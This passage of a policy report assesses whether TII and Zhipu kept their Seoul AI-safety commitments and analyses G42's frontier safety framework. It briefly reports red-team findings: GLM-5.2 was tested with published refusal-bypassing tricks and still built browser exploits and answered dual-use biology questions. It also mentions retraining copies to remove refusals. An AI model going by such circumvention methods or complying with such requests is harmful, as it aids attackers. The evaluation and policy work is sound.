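TII has steadily released language models under the name Falcon. Falcon 2 came out in the same month as the pledge, Falcon Mamba in August 2024, Falcon 3 in December 2024 and Falcon-H1 in May 2025, three months after the deadline. TII (2026) announced a small reasoning model and an Arabic model in January 2026, and it has since added a model for the Emirati dialect. Inflection and 01.AI, by contrast, may have had no new large models to write about.

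The documents that accompany these models are mostly about performance. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), published two months after the pledge, describes the training of Falcon 2 and gives its test results on reasoning, languages, code and images. The closest it comes to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It reports no test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. For Falcon-H1-34B, the largest model TII has released since signing, the model card (the public description posted with a model's files) lists 24 benchmark scores. None measures dangerous abilities or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

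Users of Falcon 2 agree to TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which prohibits breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt others, and defaming or harassing people. In December 2024, seven months after the pledge, TII attached the same four rules to Falcon 3. Someone who built a biological weapon with Falcon would break at least two of them, even though the policy does not mention weapons. But these rules apply to people who already have the model, whereas a safety framework covers what the developer checks before release.

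No safety framework, capability threshold, severe-risk evaluation or red-teaming result appears in the main text of the Falcon 2 report, the Falcon-H1-34B model card, the Falcon 2 licence or the 2024 acceptable-use policies, or on the Falcon home page as of November 2026. TII may have run evaluations or red-teaming privately. A framework could also be elsewhere on its websites, but if METR had not found it by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it would hardly count as public.

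### The case that TII broke its pledge

The accusation is simple enough to set out in full:

1. TII signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024.
2. The commitments required every signatory to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.
3. TII had published no framework by then.
4. A signatory that misses a deadline it agreed to has broken its pledge.

TII broke its pledge. Nobody disputes that it signed, and METR's March 2025 list includes no framework from it. The pledge was voluntary, but that doesn't excuse TII from keeping it. TII could seriously contest only the premise that the duty to publish covered every signatory.

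TII's best defence would be that the commitments apply only to frontier AI and that Falcon has never been at that level. No public statement shows TII making this defence, but it is worth testing because any other signatory with modest models could also use it.

### How far Falcon is from the frontier

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. TII compared Falcon-H1-34B only with other models whose weights anyone can download. The table adds the scores that OpenAI and Google reported for their leading models of spring 2025, just before Falcon-H1 came out.

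| Model | Score on GPQA Diamond | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | Google |
| o3 | 83% | OpenAI |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51% | TII |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 50% | TII |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | TII |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | TII |

The developers ran their tests differently, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro work through a problem at length before answering, so a difference of a few points is not meaningful, but a gap of more than thirty points is. Falcon-H1-34B was a good model for its size but far from the best.

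TII also trailed the leading developers when it signed. Malartic and colleagues report that Falcon 2 scored 58% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge. OpenAI had reported 86% for GPT-4 fourteen months before the summit.

TII's own publicity makes the defence slightly awkward. Hakim Hacid, one of its lead researchers, told Aletihad that its Arabic model shows an ability to build AI that can "compete at the highest global levels". He was talking about a ranking of models on Arabic, where the 34-billion-parameter Falcon beat open models twice its size. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about efficiency, reporting that the flagship matches or outperforms models of up to 70 billion parameters. Neither claim puts Falcon level with the world's most capable models, and it is not frontier AI under the pledge's definition.

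### Whether a weaker developer still had to publish

TII had no frontier models, so it did not break its promise to test them or to halt dangerous ones. Whether it still had to publish a document depends on how one reads the ambiguous preamble.

TII was already well behind the frontier when it signed the commitments in May 2024. If developers behind the frontier have no obligations under the commitments, then TII had none when it signed, and the UK government was celebrating a signature that committed TII to nothing.

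The duty to halt a dangerous model can fairly be read as conditional, applying to TII only if its models catch up with the frontier. A defender of TII could read its whole signature this way, but that reading fits the deadline badly. The commitments set the same date for all signatories, with no exception for those behind the frontier. They also ask signatories to monitor how close their models come to a threshold, which makes sense only if the threshold is set before a model reaches it.

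Journalists at the time also read the duty broadly. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, named TII among the "smaller AI players" and described the frameworks that "each firm will establish". In Abu Dhabi, Stickings reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* that the signatories had agreed to publish safety guidelines before the next summit. Press reports do not determine what a pledge means, but TII could have corrected them if it understood its promise differently.

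Two other signatories published safety frameworks without leading the field. By March 2025, Naver, which Tech Monitor put in the same group of smaller players, had published its AI Safety Framework, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had published its AGI Readiness Policy. Their example shows that a developer can write a framework before it has a dangerous model, and METR has drafted a sample "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI" for that situation. It doesn't prove that TII was obliged to publish, since a company may do more than it is obliged to.

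Magic's policy shows how little such a document needs to contain. When one of its models passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Magic will introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before taking development much further. TII reports that Falcon-H1-34B scored 49.71%. Under the same policy, TII would have been about 0.3 percentage points short of having to start testing, though the benchmark's problems change over time, so scores taken months apart are only roughly comparable.

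On balance, TII broke its pledge, but only the part about publishing, and the breach is fairly mild. A model that scores 50% on GPQA Diamond adds little danger when anyone can already download Llama 4 Scout. But the breach leaves the public with no way of knowing what TII would do with a stronger model. If TII believes the pledge does not apply to it, it could have said so publicly, which would have been enough to start the argument.

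### Open weights and the promise not to deploy

A stronger model would be a harder problem for TII, which publishes its weights, than for a developer that keeps them private. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still meet its Seoul commitments after finding a danger, by adding a filter, blocking an account or switching the model off. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may need such measures because safeguards can perform worse than expected, and outsiders can find new ways to attack or extend a model even when its abilities have not changed.

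Once a Falcon model is released, TII has no such options. It could delete the model from the site that hosts it, but that would only stop new downloads from that site, and existing copies would still work. Small models are even harder to control, because TII designs some of them to run on laptops and ordinary processors, where no cloud provider can refuse service.

TII has also given up the legal route. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2024) grants every user of Falcon 2 a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and pass on the model, as long as they follow the rules. TII kept the right to change the acceptable-use policy, and users have to comply with the latest version. If it learned that Falcon 2 was good at finding flaws in power-station software, it could ban that use immediately, but the ban would stop only people who respect licences.

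TII has set stricter licence terms before. Companies that want to sell shared access to Falcon 180B, the large model TII released in September 2023, need a separate agreement with the institute. The purpose of this condition appears to be commercial, and it does not apply to people who run the model themselves, but it gives TII some say over the services that would reach the most users. The Falcon 2 licence has no such condition.

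The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, records in *Falcon* that TII has released Falcon-H1's weights but no training code, and only a small sample of the data behind the base model. For the purposes of the Seoul commitments this is the wrong way round, since the weights are all a person needs to misuse the model.

A developer of open models can still keep the promise not to deploy, but it has to do so before release. Its framework would mostly set out which tests to run before uploading (including tests on a copy retrained to remove its refusals), which result stops the upload, and who can overrule the team that wants to publish. The safety margin should be wider than for a private model, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

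A release rule would also settle whether Aaraj's two commitments in Seoul are compatible. A developer can promise both to open its models and to withhold dangerous ones only if the first promise has an exception. TII says on the Falcon home page that it decided "to open source or open access all our Falcon models". This probably describes the models so far and doesn't commit TII to opening every future one, but outsiders can't tell without a framework.

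### Whether state ownership explains the silence

Neither TII nor its parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council, is known to have explained the missing framework. In Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, Ray O. Johnson, whom the article names as TII's chief executive, describes Abu Dhabi's research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". Faisal Al Bannai, who runs the council, talks there about greater transparency through the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit that promotes Falcon as an open project. The article credits TII with work on safety evaluation and deployment frameworks, but it identifies no document and does not mention the Seoul pledge. On the Falcon home page, TII also promises mechanisms for dealing with AI's effects on society but names none.

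Government ownership could explain why TII has not published a framework. Officials might prefer that TII make no promises to foreign governments about when it will stop, or the council might never have asked for a framework. No public evidence favors one explanation over the other. Four private signatories also published nothing, and G42 did publish under some of the same overseers, which counts against ownership as a general explanation.

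Weak models cannot be the whole explanation either. Naver and Magic published safety frameworks despite having modest models, while Mistral and MiniMax have much stronger models and have not published.

Open weights may explain the missing framework better than state ownership does. A developer that releases its models' weights would have to admit in a framework that it can never take a model back, and then explain when it would refuse to release one. That is uncomfortable for an institute whose reputation rests on openness. Mistral is privately owned and faces the same difficulty. But Meta has released open models and published a framework, so this is only a plausible motive.

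Ownership matters more for who could have gotten a framework published. The Abu Dhabi government could have asked TII for one at any point in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, or since, whereas Mistral's investors would have to persuade its management to publish one.

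## Zhipu AI and Chinese state backing

Chinese local governments hold only minority stakes in Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, so they cannot direct it as Abu Dhabi can direct TII. But the Chinese state can also give Zhipu orders as its regulator. In December 2024, an industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry produced a separate safety pledge, which Zhipu also signed.

Zhipu has not published a safety framework under either pledge.

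### What Zhipu has published with its models

Zhipu cannot argue, as TII can, that its models are weak. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026. It scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50% for TII's Falcon-H1-34B. CAISI rated its overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A strict reading of the Seoul definition of frontier AI might exclude a model six months behind, but it would also put most signatories out of scope most of the time.

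CAISI also looked for Zhipu's own test results in each area. It found none for cyber capability, safeguards against misuse, or agent security (how well a model resists instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or document).

In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that are plainly criminal and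 accepts ones that look like ordinary technical work.

There are two reasons to be careful with CAISI's comparison. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu may use on its online service, while the American models had their filters on. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on its trade blacklist. Still, anyone who downloads the weights can run GLM-5.2 without filters too. CAISI's score for the model on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, was 21%, close to the 24% Zhipu later reported.

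### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In its most cautious act since Seoul, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could test the model in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

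The model's scores explain the caution. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports that the model scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, and writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much.

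The delay resembles the procedure in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. But Zhipu had published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would have stopped the release. Zhipu also announced the length of the delay at the start. Testing might have led it to extend the delay, but a commitment not to deploy has to include the possibility of never releasing the weights.

The protections also work poorly with open weights. ChinaTechNews lists three: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. As with Mistral's Large 4, the first two don't apply to people who run their own copies, and users can undo the third. When Zhipu announced the model, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used it.

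The weights are now public, and the model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. The card has no safety section and gives no refusal rates or findings from the two weeks of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, and this requirement has no end date.

American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a rival Chinese open model, never achieved the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI. The danger may therefore be smaller than it sounds, but Kimi K3 scored only 32% on that benchmark in Zhipu's tests, so the finding is weak evidence about a model that scored 54%.

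### How the AI Safety Index graded Zhipu

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu an overall grade of D-, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Zhipu ranked fifth of nine companies. In the previous edition, in December 2025, it received a D and ranked fifth of eight, according to Fortune (2025). Seven outside experts set the July grades before the GLM-5.3 delay, so the delay did not affect the score.

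| Area | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- | B+ |

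The institute says companies without a safety framework got some credit in the safety frameworks category for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud got a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has the same grade as Zhipu in five of the six areas and a better one in governance. The grades therefore provide no evidence that signing changed how Zhipu works.

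Zhipu is more open than its low grades suggest. The institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers, and Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey. Mistral and xAI, both Seoul signatories, did not answer.

### China's own safety pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the work on the Chinese pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced it in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says he thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, since some of the language is identical.

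Zhipu was one of the first seventeen companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which lists it under its legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. The list also includes 01.AI, as Beijing Zero One Everything, and MiniMax, as Shanghai Xiyu, so all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have made both pledges. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments seven months before the Chinese ones, while 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Chinese ones first.

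| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | frontier models only | AI in general |
| Thresholds | levels of severe risk that would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards are not enough | do not develop or deploy | no promise |
| Publication | a safety framework by February 2025 | disclosure of safety measures and risks, with no set document or date |
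| Testing | for severe risks, taking account of outside results as appropriate | red-teaming before each release or update |
| Responsibility | roles and resources | a named leader and specialist teams |
| Open-source models | no specific clause | "appropriate safety measures" |
| Home government | possible tester, adviser and recipient of details | no stated role |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese pledge lacks a promise not to deploy. A company can meet every clause and still release a model it knows to be dangerous, provided it tested the model and told the public about the risks. The threshold clause is also weaker, because signatories do not have to explain where a "baseline" lies, check how close a model is to it, or do anything in particular when a model reaches it. The word could mean a limit that no model may cross, but the pledge does not require signatories to treat it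 that way. Singer suggests that the Chinese government saw red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to use AI to boost the economy.

The testing clauses also address different dangers. For large models, the Chinese signatories prioritize testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. These tests might catch a model that gives bad medical advice, but not necessarily one that helps someone build a weapon.

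The Chinese pledge suits Zhipu better on two points. It has a clause on open-source models, which the Seoul commitments lack, although several Seoul signatories release weights. Its signatories also promise to inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The GLM-5.3 card is disappointing by that standard, because it presents the jump in cyber capability as an achievement and does not mention the risk. Zhipu did warn about the risk when it announced the model, which probably counts under "or others". Zhipu's record under the Chinese pledge is therefore also thin.

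CAICT announced a revised version in Shanghai in July 2025. The revision adds clauses on preventing frontier AI risks and on international cooperation, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT also said it would work with the signatories to put the pledge into practice through disclosure and testing, a role nobody has for the Seoul commitments.

### Loyal to Beijing's rules, or just late

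One explanation for Zhipu's silence is that it answers to its own state and regards a pledge hosted by Britain and South Korea as secondary. Singer gives a good reason for a Chinese company to take this view. Recommendations that AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that ignores an AIIA pledge may be ignoring rules that later become law. The Future of Life Institute takes a similar view, and describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. However, the same sentence appears in its advice to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so it is better evidence about Chinese companies in general than about Zhipu.

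This explanation works only if Beijing asks for something in place of a safety framework, and it has asked for little that is binding on severe risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that issued rules on generative AI, then relied on yearly updates to a guidance document rather than rushing to make more binding law. Chinese developers also seem free to publish frameworks of their own. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute, wrote one with Concordia AI in 2025. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to risks including cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that do AI research without control.

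Zhipu sometimes acts without waiting for instructions from Beijing. In July 2026, when Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie argued publicly that security comes from openness, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). That month, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close. About five weeks later, Zhipu delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights. It may have been trying to show Beijing that developers could manage the risk themselves, but there is no public evidence of this.

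A more ordinary explanation is that Zhipu is one of several companies that signed the commitments and did not follow through. The best comparisons are 01.AI and MiniMax, which made the same two pledges under the same regulator and have no known state investor with real influence. Neither has published a framework. MiniMax is the stronger comparison because 01.AI may no longer build frontier models.

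Zhipu looks slightly better than MiniMax on delaying the release of weights for safety reasons, which MiniMax had not publicly done before August 2026, if the Concordia researcher is right. Zhipu looks worse on the deadline, since it had nearly nine months to write a framework and MiniMax had three days. Both frameworks are now nearly two years late.

The domestic pledge does not excuse Zhipu, which agreed in Seoul to set risk thresholds and not to deploy models whose risks it could not keep below them. The model's test scores seem to have prompted Zhipu to act. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the first version of the Chinese pledge, yet it removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, as Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Moonshot's model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark.

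### The American blacklist

The United States added Zhipu to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, a few weeks before the deadline for publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that American officials accuse Zhipu of supporting the Chinese military, an accusation the company denies. No public source connects the listing to the missing framework.

There may be a connection. Companies sign international pledges partly to earn goodwill abroad, but Zhipu's signature did not protect it from American sanctions. Most of the state money in Zhipu also arrived after the sanctions, which may have made opinion in China matter more to the company.

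The timing suggests that the blacklist mattered little, because Zhipu had already gone almost eight months without publishing when it was listed. MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing either, and neither is known to be on the list. Zhipu also kept talking to foreign critics, answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. The listing could have given it a reason to publish. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, and a company that Washington distrusts would benefit more than most from a document showing when it would refuse to release such a model.

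## What G42's safety framework promises and how it compares with private ones

G42 is the only one of the three state-tied signatories that has said publicly what it would do if one of its models became dangerous. G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, and mentioned at the top of the announcement that it had signed the Seoul commitments. G42 acknowledges on its website that it collaborated on the text with SaferAI and METR, two non-profits that also compare such frameworks.

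The basic mechanism is the one most private signatories use, with capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards.

### The two dangers G42 watches for

G42 set capability thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and called this an initial list.

A model crosses the biological threshold if it can enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice, or if it can help someone design a new weapon with substantially greater potential for damage. METR, which quotes the framework at length, also records a promise about biological design tools, specialised models that propose such things as new proteins. G42 acknowledges that researchers have studied the risks of these tools less and calls it critical to develop measures for them, but gives no date.

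A model reaches G42's cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. OpenAI's nearest equivalent requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, so a model might reach G42's threshold sooner. Including unsecured targets is sensible, because an attack on a badly protected water plant can still hurt many people. But G42 does not define "powerful" or "critical", so it will have to decide case by case which attacks and damage qualify.

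The biological threshold is easier to compare, because several private developers describe the same worry in similar words.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | someone with introductory biology experience | develop a biological weapon | not stated |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | people with basic technical backgrounds | make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | not stated |
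| OpenAI (version 2) | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | create a known biological or chemical threat | the tools available in 2021 |
| Amazon | someone who is not an expert | reliably produce and deploy any of the four kinds of weapon | public research and existing tools |

A threshold without a baseline doesn't specify how much help is too much, since even a university textbook helps a beginner. OpenAI and Amazon name a baseline, while G42 and Anthropic rely on judgement. Read literally, G42's threshold is also harder to reach than Anthropic's, because a model has to do more for a person with one biology course than for an engineering graduate. A model could therefore be a real help to the graduate without reaching G42's threshold.

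G42's threshold leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the safeguards it triggers must stop users from getting advice on these as well as on biological weapons. A model that was dangerous only because it could help with chemical weapons would therefore never trigger the safeguards.

### How G42 decides whether a model has crossed a line

G42 promises to test its models throughout their lifecycle, beginning with a simple check on public and in-house benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too.

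This shortcut is reasonable for a company whose models trail the leaders. It depends on the benchmarks tracking the dangerous ability, which is least certain for specialised models, and on somebody having tested the outside model properly. But it will probably cover fewer of G42's models as they improve. OpenAI has described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so the best models are no longer good examples of safe ones. G42 would have to compare its models with older and weaker ones, and a strong new model would fail that check.

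If the preliminary check cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 moves on to in-depth tests. Its testers are supposed to draw out everything the model can do through careful prompting, access to tools, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They also have to overcome its refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and attackers are good at getting round refusals. G42 adds that it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a provision that METR does not quote from any private framework.

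### Four levels of safeguards

The framework has four deployment levels, which concern the misuse of products that G42 has released, and four security levels, which concern the theft of model weights and sensitive data. The table combines the definitions METR quotes with the examples on G42's website.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | foundational safeguards, with nothing added for dangerous abilities | nothing added; open-source release possible |
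| 2 | even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; real-time monitoring and prompt filtering | theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group; access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | resists sophisticated attempts at misuse; red-teaming and phased release | resists concerted attempts that have state support; encryption and shared control of access |
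| 4 | resists concerted attempts that have state support | resists concerted attempts that have state support |

The two existing thresholds appear to call for level 2. When a model reaches one of them, G42 will write a more advanced threshold that requires, for example, level 3. Until then, nothing triggers levels 3 and 4. G42 also describes the top two security levels in almost the same words, so it is hard to tell how they differ. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar gap, because it did not define the security its next tier of models would need.

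G42's security levels also determine which models it can release openly, a question that TII has left open. Only level 1 allows open-source release. Level 2 requires G42 to make it highly unlikely that a criminal will obtain a model's weights, so any model that needs level 2 has to stay private. Google DeepMind lets itself accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. METR quotes no such exception from G42. TII, which shares some overseers with G42, could adopt G42's rule in a sentence.

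### When work must stop

If G42 cannot reach the level of deployment safeguards a model needs, its framework says it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the level of security the model needs, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

Suppose G42 trains a model that gives real help with a biological weapon to someone who has taken one biology course. Under the framework, events should go roughly like this:

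1. The model does better on biology benchmarks than any outside model that testers have cleared, so G42 cannot presume it is safe.
2. Testers retrain a copy to stop it refusing, connect it to tools and find that a beginner could follow its advice. The model has reached the biological threshold.
3. G42 adds filters and monitoring, then asks testers to get past them. If a determined tester can still reliably get weapons advice, G42 must restrict deployment.
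4. G42 checks whether a state-sponsored thief could take the weights. If it cannot make that highly unlikely, it must pause further development.
5. G42 rewrites the framework to set a higher threshold with stronger safeguards.

The requirement that deployment be "restricted" is weak because G42 could comply by selling the model to a few approved customers instead of withdrawing it. The rules for deployment and development are also separate, so if the filters fail but the weights are secure, G42 may keep making the model more capable. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is stricter because it rules out both development and deployment when no safeguard is enough.

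G42 can fairly argue that stopping a model's training because a filter failed would do little to prevent misuse by outsiders, since a model on a secure server cannot help a terrorist. That argument does not cover a model that causes harm by itself during training, a danger for which G42 has no threshold.

Private frameworks differ a lot on this point. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while Amazon promises only not to deploy. Meta promises to stop development, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that matched a rival's might not trigger the promise. Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's current text also make allowances for what competitors do.

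METR quotes no clause that gives G42 that excuse. Anthropic went further in the other direction in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed its unilateral pause commitments. Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers who scored the twelve frameworks, note that Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length. On paper, G42's short rule about pausing is now firmer than Anthropic's.

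### Who runs the framework

G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee the work. Aletihad lists its four members:

- Andrew Jackson, chief responsible AI officer, who leads it
- Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk
- Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI
- Martin Edelman, general counsel

Four G42 executives review the company's most capable models, investigate reports of rule violations, plan the response and propose changes to the framework. Serious breaches go to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any changes to the framework.

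At least every six months, G42 has to give the board and the committee an internal report with detailed results of its capability tests. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that outside AI safety experts contribute to the company's risk analysis.

G42 promises an annual external audit of whether it complies with the framework and an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate. It does not name an auditor or promise to publish the findings in either clause. That is normal for the industry, since all twelve developers score zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

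G42 says it will publish an annual transparency report, share threat intelligence with industry partners, and give the UAE government "more detailed information".

According to its timetable, G42 still had to build much of this in February 2025. It planned to set up its governance, basic security and definitions of dangerous abilities in the first six months, followed by red-teaming exercises, monitoring and the scaling up of safeguards in months 6 to 12. From February 2026 the plan is vaguer, with "continuous improvements" and external collaboration. G42 met the Seoul deadline with a document and a committee, and gave itself another year for much of the practical work. Magic similarly promised to publish a full set of mitigations later.

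### The state as a customer and as an overseer

G42's framework describes states mostly as attackers. Its upper levels of protection are meant to protect against thieves and hackers with support from "state programs". It describes the government closest to G42 as a partner that receives information.

No clause that METR or SaferAI quotes covers use by the UAE's own government. The deployment levels apply to products that G42 deploys externally, and are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from "bad actors". A ministry that bought a G42 model would probably count as an external customer, but G42 is unlikely to consider it a bad actor. A security agency might want a model because it automates cyberattacks, and the framework gives no guidance on whether G42 should supply it.

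METR quotes no such rule from the private frameworks either, so G42's omission is ordinary. It is more serious at G42 because the company's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he could be the supplier and, in effect, the customer.

The framework is also unclear about who may overrule the Governance Board. The board must pass serious breaches to the Executive Leadership Committee, but no quoted clause covers what happens if the committee or the company's directors want to release a model that the board thinks is unsafe. The chairman could order the release without breaking any of the rules about the board.

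OpenAI's framework is clearer than G42's about who decides, though not necessarily safer. The chief executive makes the final decision, a safety committee of directors can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. Naver leaves the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk committee. G42 is among the nine developers that score 10% or less for a board-level risk committee.

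Copying OpenAI or Naver would not solve G42's problem, because giving its directors more power would also give more power to the official who chairs the board. A body that the chairman could not overrule would help more. Anthropic comes closest to having one in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board of directors. Anthropic consults the trust on changes to its policy and gives it reports on capabilities and safeguards, but according to the published policy, the trust only gives advice on these matters.

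### Dangers the framework leaves out

G42 has no threshold for automated AI research, where a model speeds up the development of better models, or for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. On its website, G42 mentions "Autonomous Operation and Advanced Manipulation" only as possible future additions.

Aletihad reported that G42's thresholds covered autonomous decision-making as well as biological and cyber risks, and The National listed autonomous operations among the areas that G42 would analyse. METR's comparison, however, lists only the biological and cyber risks. Most likely, G42 considered autonomy in its risk analysis but set no threshold for it.

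Three private frameworks, from Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, also cover neither automated AI research nor loss of control. The other eight cover at least one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the one METR compares, has risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation. G42 is one of only three developers, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to score above 10% for explaining why it left out certain risks.

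G42 is well behind the leading AI companies and so is unlikely to be the first to build a model that does AI research without people. For now, this gap therefore matters less at G42 than it would at OpenAI. But automated AI research would need a great deal of computing power, and G42 took over the data-centre operator Khazna in 2020. The clauses METR quotes concern G42's own models, not those that customers might train on its machines.

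### METR's nine elements

METR finds all nine of its common elements in six of the twelve frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's has eight, lacking only a condition for halting development, while xAI's has six and Cohere's has four. By this measure, G42's framework is as complete as those of the largest private developers.

A framework gets credit in the count for mentioning a subject, however loosely. xAI gets credit for a condition on deployment because it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. G42 gets the same credit for promising to restrict deployment, though it gives no number. A reader who cares about precision might prefer xAI's condition, even though its framework has fewer elements overall.

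### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's method goes further into the wording. Stelling and colleagues took principles of risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance and turned them into 65 criteria. These fall into four groups:

- identification: how the company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm
- analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts and how it measures whether it has reached that limit
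- treatment: which safeguards it uses and how it checks that they work
- governance: who decides, who checks the decision and who finds out about it

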